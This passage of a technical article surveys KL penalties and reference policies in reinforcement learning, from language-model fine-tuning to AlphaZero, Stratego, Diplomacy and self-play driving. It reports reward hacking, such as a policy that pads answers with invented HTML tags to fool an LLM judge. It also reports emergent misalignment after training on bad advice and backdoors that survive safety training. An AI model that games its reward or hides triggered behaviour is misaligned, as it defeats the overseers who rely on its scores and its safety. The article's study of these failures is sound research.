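| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed 90 to 92% of the misalignment on general questions. The rate stayed above the original model's 0.08%, though a rate that low rests on very few misaligned replies. On the training subject, the model still learned much of the bad behaviour. Each number comes from a single run, but the larger Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar pattern.

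These models learned from fixed answers instead of rewards, so the closed-form solution doesn't apply to them directly. Kaczér and colleagues also measured the divergence only on the training answers, but the protection still carried over to general questions outside the training data.

A safe reference wasn't enough by itself. LDIFS, another defence in the study, used the same safe original model as its reference, but penalised the distance between the two models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities. It had almost no effect. With the security data, 24.4% of general replies were misaligned, compared with 26.3% with no defence. Since the two methods had the same reference, the difference must come from how they measured departures from it or how heavily they penalised them.

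The penalty impeded learning much more on some tasks than on others. Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide swap meanings. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three harder levels. With the penalty, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. In a small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with one.

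This may be because the original model is confident about what a plus sign means but unsure about Faroese. Changing a confident answer takes far more KL divergence than settling an uncertain one. Rudner and colleagues' robots had a similar problem when their reference policies were too certain. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often real tasks resemble the algebra problems.

Mixing 5% of ordinary, helpful answers into the training data gave comparable protection without a KL penalty. The answers were selected because an aligned model assigned them much higher probability than misaligned models did. This cut misalignment on general questions by 94% on average. The model still learned the new algebra, but its replies were incoherent more often than with the KL penalty.

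The penalty's protection also seems easy to undo. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. The defence also assumes that the original model is safe. If a developer uses the model trained on bad security advice as the reference for a new stage, with a reward that scores misaligned and aligned answers alike, the optimal policy will still give misaligned answers to about 26% of the general questions, at any β.

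Hidden faults are even harder to remove. Kaczér and colleagues also mention experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors, bad behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, survived later safety training. If the reference has a backdoor, a KL penalty adds to the problem. The backdoor is invisible until the trigger appears, and then the KL term penalises the policy for behaving any better than the reference.

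### Resetting the reference during training

Designers can also reset the reference to the current policy during training. Each round that reaches its optimum then multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), up to normalization. After i such rounds the policy is π_i ∝ π_0 · exp(i·r/β), which is also the optimum of a single run from π_0 with penalty strength β/i.

Suppose the original reference policy exploits an error in the reward once in 10,000 responses. This hack earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. At β = 0.2, each round multiplies the odds of the hack by exp(5), or about 148.

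| Round | Probability of the hack | Divergence from the current reference | Divergence from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01% | | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.06 nats | 0.06 nats |
| 2 | 69% | 2.3 nats | 5.7 nats |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.4 nats | 9.2 nats |

With a fixed reference, the hack would have stayed at 1.5% however long training ran. The third column shows what a developer would see in the training logs. Its entries add up to 2.7 nats, but the policy's divergence from its starting point is 9.2 nats, because KL divergences don't add up like distances. The third round even looks uneventful, although by then the policy does almost nothing except exploit the error. Developers who reset the reference can avoid being misled by keeping the original and also measuring the divergence from it.

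A low initial probability gives little protection here. A hack that starts at one in ten billion reaches 88% after five rounds. The cap on the multiplier also rises, from exp(R/β) to exp(i·R/β) after i rounds. With R/β = 10, a harm rate of one in a trillion can reach 91% after three rounds.

Designers who expect ten rounds can compensate by strengthening the penalty, multiplying β by ten. The ideal end point will then be the same as for a single run with the original β, which leaves no obvious reason to run ten rounds.

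### How a fixed reference can stall training

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training with a fixed reference can become extremely slow to approach the optimum, even if the starting policy finds the best response easily. They call the cause *coverage collapse*, in which the probability of the best response falls almost to zero while the average reward rises.

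A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose the policy has three possible responses:

- The best response earns 1 and has a probability of 10%.
- A decent response earns 0.9 and has a probability of 70%.
- A bad response earns 0 and has a probability of 20%.

The average reward is 0.73. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and many others descend, follows the gradient of the average reward. If the policy has a separate score for each response, the algorithm changes that score in proportion to

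π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward ).

The decent response is only slightly better than average, but its score rises by 0.119 because it is so common. The best response's score rises by only 0.027. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the average reward to 0.76 but lowers the probability of the best response from 10% to 9.7%. The closed-form solution would have raised that probability. At β = 1, for instance, the optimal policy gives the best response a probability of 12.4%.

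Huang and colleagues construct an extreme case of this effect. The starting policy gives the best response a probability of at least one in six, and the algorithm uses exact gradients. Before the average reward comes within ε of the maximum, the probability of the best response falls by a factor that grows like exp(1/√ε). Training then takes exponentially many steps to recover, because the gradient depends on a response that the policy almost never gives.

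A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this at any strength that lets the policy get within ε of the maximum reward. Getting that close requires β to be of the order of ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak has a noticeable effect only after the probability of the best response has fallen almost to zero. A stronger penalty would preserve the best response, but would also hold the policy too close to its starting point to reach the required reward.

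Resets remove the conflict. Each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy near its current reference, where the gradients are still informative. The policy improves a little, the reference catches up, and the next round starts from there. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, then after t rounds

maximum reward − average reward ≤ β · ln(C) / t,

where C is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting policy's probability of giving a best response. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same limit holds when each round comes close enough to its optimum. On most prompts, the policy also never becomes less than half as likely as the starting policy to give a best response.

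With β = 1 and C = 6, 180 rounds bring the average reward within 0.01 of the maximum. About 4,600 rounds are enough with C = 10²⁰, which is the value when the agent must get twenty actions in a row exactly right and the reference chooses each one uniformly from ten options. But an agent trained from scratch still has to sample a number of responses that grows in proportion to C. Resets prevent training from losing good behaviour that the starting policy already had, but they don't help it find behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces.

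The best response in these theorems is the one with the highest reward, which in practice means the highest proxy reward. If a hack earns the most, the theorems guarantee that training with resets will end up at the hack. Training with a fixed reference and a strong penalty would have stopped well short of it. If the hack starts out rare, coverage collapse under a weak penalty might also have kept training from reaching it for a very long time, though only by luck.

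The full guarantees cover tasks with a single response and policies that adjust weights on fixed features, much like training only the last layer of a network. Huang and colleagues expect the main ideas to apply more widely, but note that long responses and multi-step tasks may behave differently.

### Resets in practice

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of a reset schedule. It reports on a prolonged training method called ProRL. NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. The training problems covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, all with answers that a program could check. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight runs.

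NVIDIA reset the reference policy when scores on held-out problems dropped or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule. Each reset replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. The first came after programming scores had fallen sharply. Two more came in the sixth and seventh runs, after progress had levelled off. According to NVIDIA, without resets the KL term comes to dominate the objective as the policy moves away from the reference, until updates shrink to almost nothing.

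The final model scored 14.7% higher than the starting model on mathematics, 13.9% higher on code and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The model often made no progress on the harder puzzles, which fits the limit that coverage imposes. The effect of the resets is hard to isolate because each one also cleared the optimiser state and often coincided with new data or settings.

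During the third run, between resets, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping. In the next two runs, NVIDIA changed the reward to penalise responses that didn't end properly. The fault was obvious because responses suddenly became much longer. A less visible fault could have passed into the next reference policy unless someone checked for it before the reset, and scores on mathematics and code wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

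NVIDIA's penalty was very weak, with β = 0.0001. For rewards between 0 and 1, the cap exp(R/β) would have more than 4,300 digits. This estimate is rough because the training algorithm rescales rewards, but a penalty this small can't keep rare harm rare, even without resets. NVIDIA used it to stabilise training and keep the responses varied.

Other developers also reset the reference. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's training procedures, including the one for R1, among the methods that periodically update it. They also find that the objective for Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models has resets built in, because it compares each new policy with the latest one instead of the original. A developer can therefore truthfully say it trained a model with KL regularisation even though nothing ties the final model to the one it started from. Agents that learn games by self-play also often use moving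 references.

### Resets and errors in the reward

According to the formula, resets should be no better than a weaker penalty at avoiding errors in the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found in experiments that resets were considerably better.

The researchers trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "gold" judgements that stood in for human opinion, and a smaller model trained on those judgements supplied the proxy reward. For each policy, they measured how often the gold model scored its summaries above human-written ones. With a carefully tuned fixed KL penalty, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 62.2% of comparisons. With a reset every 200 steps, it won 78.1%, more than a Pythia model almost three times its size trained with a fixed penalty. Resets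 also raised the larger Pythia's win rate from 68.5% to 76.4% and Qwen2.5-0.5B's from 54.1% to 70.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't benefit, winning 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

The researchers then checked whether resets worked simply by weakening the penalty. None of the lower values of β they tried with a fixed reference matched the resets. They also kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i, so that the ideal optimum in every round was the same as with resets. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets. In another comparison, runs with and without resets reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward.

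The two methods have the same ideal optimum but produced policies of different quality, so the difference must come from the path that training took. The paper's explanation is based on the *gradient norm*, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the network's parameters change. At the start of each round, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm fell and the proxy scored the policy's summaries more accurately. Each new round therefore started in a region where the proxy was more reliable.

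This helps reconcile the experiments with the worked example, in which three rounds turned a rare hack into near-certain behaviour. The example assumes that every round reaches its optimum, even for responses the policy hardly ever gives. In real training, the policy learns only from the responses it samples. Sampling 256 responses per step for 200 steps produces about 51,000 responses. A one-in-10,000 hack would turn up about five times in the first round, and a one-in-a-million hack probably not at all. Resets could keep the policy in regions where such errors are uncommon and still amplify any hack the policy has already begun to use.

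The benefit of resets also depends on the method and the task. Resets made almost no difference to DPO, an algorithm that learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. In a second set of experiments, on general instruction following, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with resets (49.2%) than with an ordinary KL penalty (52.8%).

### Penalising steepness instead of divergence

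If a low gradient norm is what protects the policy, designers can aim for it directly. *Gradient regularisation* subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective and needs no reference policy. The algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, recalculates it, and uses the change in the gradient to steer towards flatter regions.

If similar answers deserve similar rewards, then when the proxy gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy reward is therefore probably exploiting an error, while a policy on a broad plateau is less likely to be.

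*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests the method on school mathematics with two kinds of reward. In one, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a small language model, given the correct answer, scores the response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
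|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is a clear case of reward hacking. Without regularisation, the judge's scores went up while the share of problems solved fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies filled their responses with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to misgrade them. The KL penalty prevented most of this, and gradient regularisation prevented more of it.

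Gradient regularisation also beat the KL penalty on instruction-following at all three model sizes, with 59.2% against 52.8% at 3 billion parameters. Its advantage was greatest when the reward model was least accurate. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better.

These results suggest that not all of the protection comes from the reference policy, since gradient regularisation, which uses no reference, prevented more reward hacking than a KL penalty towards a sensible one. But the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't tune the strength of either method for the mathematics runs. Gradient regularisation also looks weaker on the summaries. In a side experiment with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and one random seed, its best score was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the KL penalty and 78.1% for resets, apparently on the same measure.

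The theory also has gaps. It assumes continuous actions, but tokens are discrete, and the researchers warn that the method could steer a policy towards a broad region where the proxy is consistently wrong. For instance, if a reward model overrates every confident-sounding answer by the same amount, the gradient would not reveal the error. None of the experiments measured rare, serious harm. A flat optimum doesn't imply a low harm rate, and gradient regularisation has no equivalent of the cap exp(R/β).

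### Training without a penalty

Several recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty, including DAPO, an open reinforcement learning system whose components many others have adopted, and the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. The usual argument is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, and a penalty hinders this. The mathematics results above are consistent with this choice. When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points, and it helped only when the policy could fool the judge.

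NVIDIA replies that the argument holds mainly for base models that have had no fine-tuning, and that a well-prepared starting model still benefits from a small penalty. In its tests, training with no penalty quickly led to *entropy collapse*, in which the policy settles on a narrow set of responses and stops exploring. A small KL penalty slowed this, as did a change to PPO-style clipping taken from DAPO and an entropy bonus that switches on when variety falls too low. Designers who want the penalty only to preserve variety can therefore use one of the other two methods instead.

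Dropping the penalty also removes the explicit reference policy, but when many policies earn the maximum reward, the starting policy still affects which of them training finds. Among Dymetman's five outputs, the three correct ones start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and any policy that gives only correct outputs earns full reward. Of these policies, the one that keeps the three outputs in their original proportions has the smallest divergence from the starting policy, at 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first output has a divergence of 2.3 nats.

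Repeated exact updates with a moving reference lead to that nearest policy, so the starting policy acts as an implicit reference even though no term in the objective refers to it. Ordinary gradient training does not follow this path, because common responses gain faster than rare ones. In the example, the first step raises the scores of the three correct outputs in the ratio 10 : 22 : 18, so the second output gains at the expense of the other two. Training still favours the outputs that the starting policy often produced, but the policy loses variety, as NVIDIA observed.

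This implicit pull decides between behaviours that earn the same reward, but it can't prevent training from favouring a behaviour that earns even slightly more. Suppose a harmful behaviour earns 0.01 more than the alternatives. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, its odds rise by about 10% and stay there. With a moving reference or no penalty, they keep rising as long as training continues. After 100 rounds with a moving reference, each solved exactly at β = 0.1, they have grown 22,000-fold.

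Several of the experiments described so far started with a good policy, and training still made it worse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to fool its judge began as a competent assistant. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on bad advice without any defence, starting from the same safe model that served as the reference in the penalised runs, and up to 26% of the models' general replies became misaligned. Those models learned from other models' answers, though, which may move a policy further from its starting point than learning from its own. The Minecraft agent of Baker and colleagues learned from its own actions, but without the KL penalty it still seems to have lost skills that its human-imitating starting policy had.

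An agent trained from scratch starts from a random network, so its implicit reference is random behaviour. If a harmful and a harmless behaviour earn equal reward, which one the agent learns depends on chance in initialisation and early exploration. After some training, each update starts from habits shaped by earlier rewards, and training without a penalty will tend to keep even the harmful habits if they do not reduce reward.

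## Reference policies produced by self-play

An agent that learns by playing against copies of itself can supply its own reference policy. Several of the strongest game-playing programs work this way, and some were trained without human games. Their designers use the KL penalty to make search efficient or to stabilize training, not to prevent harm. The reward is the result of the game, so the agent has no faulty proxy to exploit.

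### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero chooses moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations from the current position one at a time. For each position, a neural network estimates who will win and gives every legal move a probability. The search then follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π_ref(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where π_ref is the network's policy, Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total number of tries at that position, and c is a constant. Moves that the network considers likely get a bonus, which shrinks as the search tries them. After a fixed number of simulations, each move's share of the tries becomes its probability in an improved policy. AlphaZero's training then adjusts the network to match that policy, and the next search starts from the updated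 network.

According to Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, researchers generally assume that AlphaZero's designers found this rule by experiment. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, later showed that the shares of tries approximate the policy that maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ_N · KL(π_ref‖π), with λ_N = c · √N / (|A| + N),

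where |A| is the number of legal moves. AlphaZero had a KL penalty all along, although nobody had designed it as one. With c = 1 and 30 legal moves, the weight λ_N is 0.077 after 100 simulations and 0.010 after 10,000. The longer the search runs, the more it relies on its own results and the less on the network.

This divergence has the reference policy first, the opposite of the usual order in language-model training, and that changes what the penalty guarantees. The best policy is now

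π(a) = λ_N · π_ref(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the usual move is worth 0, a rare move is worth 1, and the weight is 0.1. The best policy then plays the rare move about 90% of the time, whether its reference probability is one in a million or one in a trillion. With the trained policy first and β = 0.1, the corresponding figures are 2.2% and 0.0000022%. The cap exp(R/β) doesn't apply to AlphaZero's version, because a divergence averaged over the reference policy's moves hardly registers a move that the reference almost never makes.

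AlphaZero's version of the penalty prevents the search from dropping a move that the reference often makes. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines that pay out 60% and 40% of the time. Starting from a uniform reference, the search never abandons the worse machine, although that machine's share of the tries falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of tries.

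A real search does keep very rare moves rare, but only because it has to try a move before it can learn that the move is good. If two moves look equally good at first and the network gives one of them a probability of one in a million, the search first tries that move after about a million simulations. Grill and colleagues list this as a weakness of AlphaZero. This is the coverage problem again, since the search is slow to try any move the network considers very unlikely, whether the move is good or bad.

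The penalty makes the search efficient. When Grill and colleagues computed the best policy exactly instead of counting how often the search tried each action, their version outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks. Frankston and Howard compute this policy at every position in the search tree. On Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, their method produced networks of similar quality in about a third of the training time.

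A small game from their paper shows that the search can find good play even when its reference is uniformly random. Going left ends the game with 1 point. Going right leads to a second choice, between losing 3 points and gaining 2. Random play at the second choice averages −0.5, so under the reference, going right looks worse than going left. With about 1,000 simulations, though, the best penalised policy takes the 2 points 99.6% of the time at the second choice. That makes going right worth 1.98 points, so the policy goes right 98.4% of the time.

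AlphaZero's reference policy keeps changing because the network learns from each search. Like a reference that developers reset during training, it doesn't limit how far the policy can end up from where it started. AlphaZero could therefore start from a random network and become far stronger than any human player.

### Regularised Nash dynamics in DeepNash

In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose types the opponent can't see. A predictable player loses, so good play involves bluffing and some randomness. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained an agent called DeepNash from scratch to play the game (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They aimed for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss (a *zero-sum* game), an equilibrium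 policy gets the best possible result against a worst-case opponent.

Ordinary self-play can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails, the first switches to tails too, and the second then switches to heads.

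DeepNash's algorithm, *regularised Nash dynamics*, stops the circling by repeating three steps:

1. Subtract η · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) from each player's reward for its own action, and add the same quantity for the opponent's action. The constant η plays the part of β. Each player gains what the other's penalty costs, so the game stays zero-sum.
2. Train both players until their policies stop changing. The changed game has only one resting point, and Perolat and colleagues give a quantity that falls throughout learning until the players get there.
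3. Make the resulting policies the new reference policies.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using η = 0.2 and initial reference policies that show heads 99.9% of the time. They report the result of the first round, and the results of later rounds come from solving the same equations again.

| Round | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
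| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

With a fixed reference, play would stay at the first round's result. An opponent who noticed that the second player shows heads only 26% of the time could always show tails and win about 74% of the games. With resets, both players reach the equilibrium, and the original preference for heads disappears.

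The penalty therefore has a benefit here that doesn't come from the reference policy's behavior, since it works even when that policy plays badly. But the guarantee covers only losing to an opponent in a game with exact rules and an exact reward, not harm that the score leaves out.

The penalty couldn't keep the full-size agent, DeepNash, from occasionally making obvious mistakes, because the agent's network gave even terrible moves some probability. Perolat and colleagues removed these mistakes by cutting improbable actions out of the policy, late in training and again during play. They then entered the agent in 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online games platform, where it won 42 and placed third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings.

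### Fixed and moving references in one update

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, combine two penalties in an algorithm called *magnetic mirror descent*. Each update picks the policy π that maximises

E[q_t(a)] − α · KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_t),

where q_t(a) is the current estimate of the value of action a and π_t is the current policy. The first penalty can keep a fixed reference, while the second always uses a moving one and only restrains each update. A larger η means larger steps.

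With a uniform reference and small enough steps, both players in a two-player zero-sum game converge exponentially fast to a *quantal response equilibrium*. In a game with a single decision, each player chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(value/α), so the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. The proof also covers non-uniform references, which lead to different equilibria. Without the reference penalty (α = 0), a basic version of the algorithm cycles or diverges.

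A player who makes deliberate mistakes is still exploitable. Designers can reach a Nash equilibrium instead by reducing α over time or by letting the reference trail behind the current policy, as DeepNash does. On small games such as Leduc poker, both methods did about as well as, or better than, counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for solving such games. Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks on versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. More training made their agents harder to exploit, but it didn't reliably do so for agents trained with PPO.

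These results depend on having two players with opposite interests. In that setting, any equilibrium policy gives the same guarantee. When agents have to cooperate, it matters a great deal which equilibrium policy they learn.

### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Players need temporary allies to make much progress. One player's unit can attack while an ally's unit supports it, but the two orders must match. Either ally could be the attacker, as long as both expect the same one. When players can't talk, they have to rely on shared habits, and different groups can settle on different habits that work equally well.

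Bakhtin and colleagues, whose work on huge action sets is discussed under uniform reference policies, trained an agent called DORA from scratch. On each turn, one network proposes candidate actions, and a search computes an approximate equilibrium among them. The result is then used to train both the proposal network and a second network that estimates each player's prospects.

In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of its games against it.

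The results were different in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one DORA among six copies of each opponent, and then one copy of the opponent among six DORAs. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human games. The third opponent also started from human-trained networks. It learned to evaluate positions better through self-play, but kept proposing human-like actions during its training games.

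| Other agent | One DORA among six of the others | One of the others among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Self-play from human-trained networks | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| A second DORA with a different random seed | 7.5% | 3.2% |

DORA plays very well among its own copies but below average among SearchBots, which fits the idea that it has learned different habits from people. Two DORA agents trained by the same method with different random seeds also play badly with each other, which suggests that the problem goes beyond differences from human habits. If designers used one of these agents as a reference policy, they would get one arbitrary set of habits out of many.

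### Search that stays close to human play

AlphaZero's search can also start from a human-imitating policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tests this with Maia, a set of chess networks that imitate online players at different skill levels. A larger constant c in the search rule penalizes departures from Maia's policy more strongly.

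Without search, the strongest Maia network predicted 53.2% of the moves of players at its own level. With 50 simulations per move, its accuracy rose to 54.3% at c = 2 but fell to 52.4% at c = 0.5. In Go, a moderate penalty raised the accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. The search also made the agents much stronger, and at some settings they won over 90% of their games against the plain imitator while still predicting human moves better than it did. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, which an imitator without search can't reproduce.

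For Diplomacy they designed a different search, *piKL*, in which each player i maximises

u_i(π) − β · KL(π_i‖human-imitating policy),

where u_i is the player's expected score given how everyone plays. The result predicted human moves as accurately as the imitator and was considerably stronger.

AlphaZero and the Maia experiments use the same search rule with the same kind of penalty, so comparing them gives useful evidence about the reference policy. AlphaZero, which uses its own network as the reference, often plays in ways that people find hard to understand. When the reference imitates humans, the search plays recognisably human chess. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because AlphaZero also gets its value estimates from self-play and runs longer searches.

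### Diplodocus

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses piKL in self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, is trained much like DORA, but every search includes a KL penalty for diverging from a fixed human-imitating policy.

Diplodocus also varies the strength of the penalty. During a search, it models each player's β as drawn at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so some of the modeled players stay close to human habits while others mostly pursue a high score. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own action with β = 0.0001, the same value that NVIDIA used, so the penalty hardly restricts its choice among the candidate actions. The human-imitating policy affects its play mainly by shaping its predictions of other players' actions and the candidates its network proposes.

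Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people who didn't know which player was the agent. The ranks below use Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength, and cover the 43 players, including the four agents, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
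| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The names High and Low refer to the penalties used in training. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version as the one they would most like to cooperate with. DORA's unfamiliar habits hurt it among people of mixed ability, but it still scored close to the 14.3% expected of an average player.

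BRBot complicates the case for the penalty. In training, its own moves carried no KL penalty, but the six other players copied the human-imitating policy almost exactly. It still came sixth, so an agent can evidently learn a good deal about human habits by playing among imitators, even without a penalty that keeps its own play close to theirs.

### Starting from a human policy without staying close to it

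Another agent, DNVI, started self-play from human-trained networks but had no KL penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how often each agent's most probable action matched what a person had done in about 630 games left out of the imitator's training data. The match got worse as DNVI trained, and DORA didn't become human-like either. Diplodocus-High, which had the penalty, kept its accuracy high while its score improved. Starting from human data therefore wasn't enough, and the penalty was also needed during training. Similarly, the Minecraft agent started from a human-imitating policy and lost its skills when trained without a penalty.

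Bakhtin and colleagues also had each agent play many games against a mixed population of earlier agents. These scores let us arrange the agents by human data and penalty:

| | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | DNVI: 15% | Diplodocus-High: 28% |
| No human data | DORA: 13% | No result |

For an agent trained from scratch, the most relevant case is a KL penalty toward a reference policy learned without human data, and that case is missing. DORA's network proposed candidate actions, but its search had no KL penalty for departing from the network's probabilities. DORA and Diplodocus therefore differ in both the penalty and the use of human data, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of the improvement comes from the reference policy's contents.

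To fill the cell, someone would have to train an agent as DORA was trained, but with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy or an earlier self-play policy. A strong enough penalty towards a uniform policy might make separate runs agree with each other, since it would pull them all towards the same random play. It's hard to see how it could make them agree with people, because neither the reference nor the reward contains information about which of several workable habits people use. Bakhtin and colleagues mention other methods for cooperating with people without human data. These have had some success in simplified settings, but nobody has shown that they can compete with people in large cooperative games.

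### Self-play driving with a human reference

In driving, unfamiliar habits can cause physical harm. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that self-play gives cars no reason to prefer one side of the road. Cars trained with copies of themselves may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow.

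Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained simulated cars in short scenes taken from recorded traffic. A car received a reward of 1 if it got within two metres of its goal in eight seconds and 0 otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The reward had no terms for keeping a safe distance or obeying traffic rules. They also trained a human-imitating policy on 30 minutes of driving and added a small penalty on KL(human-imitating policy‖trained policy). The two policies appear in the same order as in AlphaZero's search, so the penalty mainly discourages a car from dropping actions that people often take.

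When the trained policy controlled every car, the penalty made a small difference. In the training scenes, 2.98% of cars collided when the policy was trained with the penalty, compared with 3.97% when it was trained without it. A harder test put one car controlled by the policy among recorded human drivers. The table shows the collision rates.

| How the car learned | Training scenes | New scenes |
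|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10.1% | 14.7% |
| Among recorded drivers, no penalty | 12.6% | 19.5% |
| Among recorded drivers, with the penalty | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Imitation only | 12.0% | 14.4% |

The penalty roughly halved collisions for cars trained in self-play. Training among recorded drivers without any penalty reduced collisions nearly as much in the training scenes, much as BRBot learned human habits from the players it trained with. Cars trained with both the penalty and recorded drivers had the lowest collision rate, but they reached their goals less often and left the road more often than cars trained in self-play with the penalty.

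In new scenes, the penalised self-play cars collided about as often as the imitator but reached their goals 76% of the time, compared with 44% for the imitator. They also corrected some of the reference policy's faults. Replaying the human actions reconstructed from vehicle positions took cars off the road over 12% of the time, while the penalised cars left it 2 to 4% of the time in most of the self-play runs on the training scenes. The reward could correct this fault because a car that left the road lost its chance of reaching the goal.

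This test is rough because recorded drivers can't react. A car that does something sensible but unexpected may be hit by a recorded car whose real driver would have braked. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also didn't try a penalty towards a reference policy trained without human data, a gap their experiment shares with the Diplomacy work.

Later projects support using a human reference. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that adding 30 minutes of human driving to about 60 years of simulated self-play improved coordination with stand-ins for human drivers. Cars trained without the penalty sometimes pushed through narrow gaps, while cars trained with it waited for others to pass. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a larger model of human driving as the reference and warns that policies trained only for reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

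### Self-play driving without a human reference

The main counterexample is Gigaflow, a driving system that learns entirely in simulation without human demonstrations (Cusumano-Towner et al., *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road.

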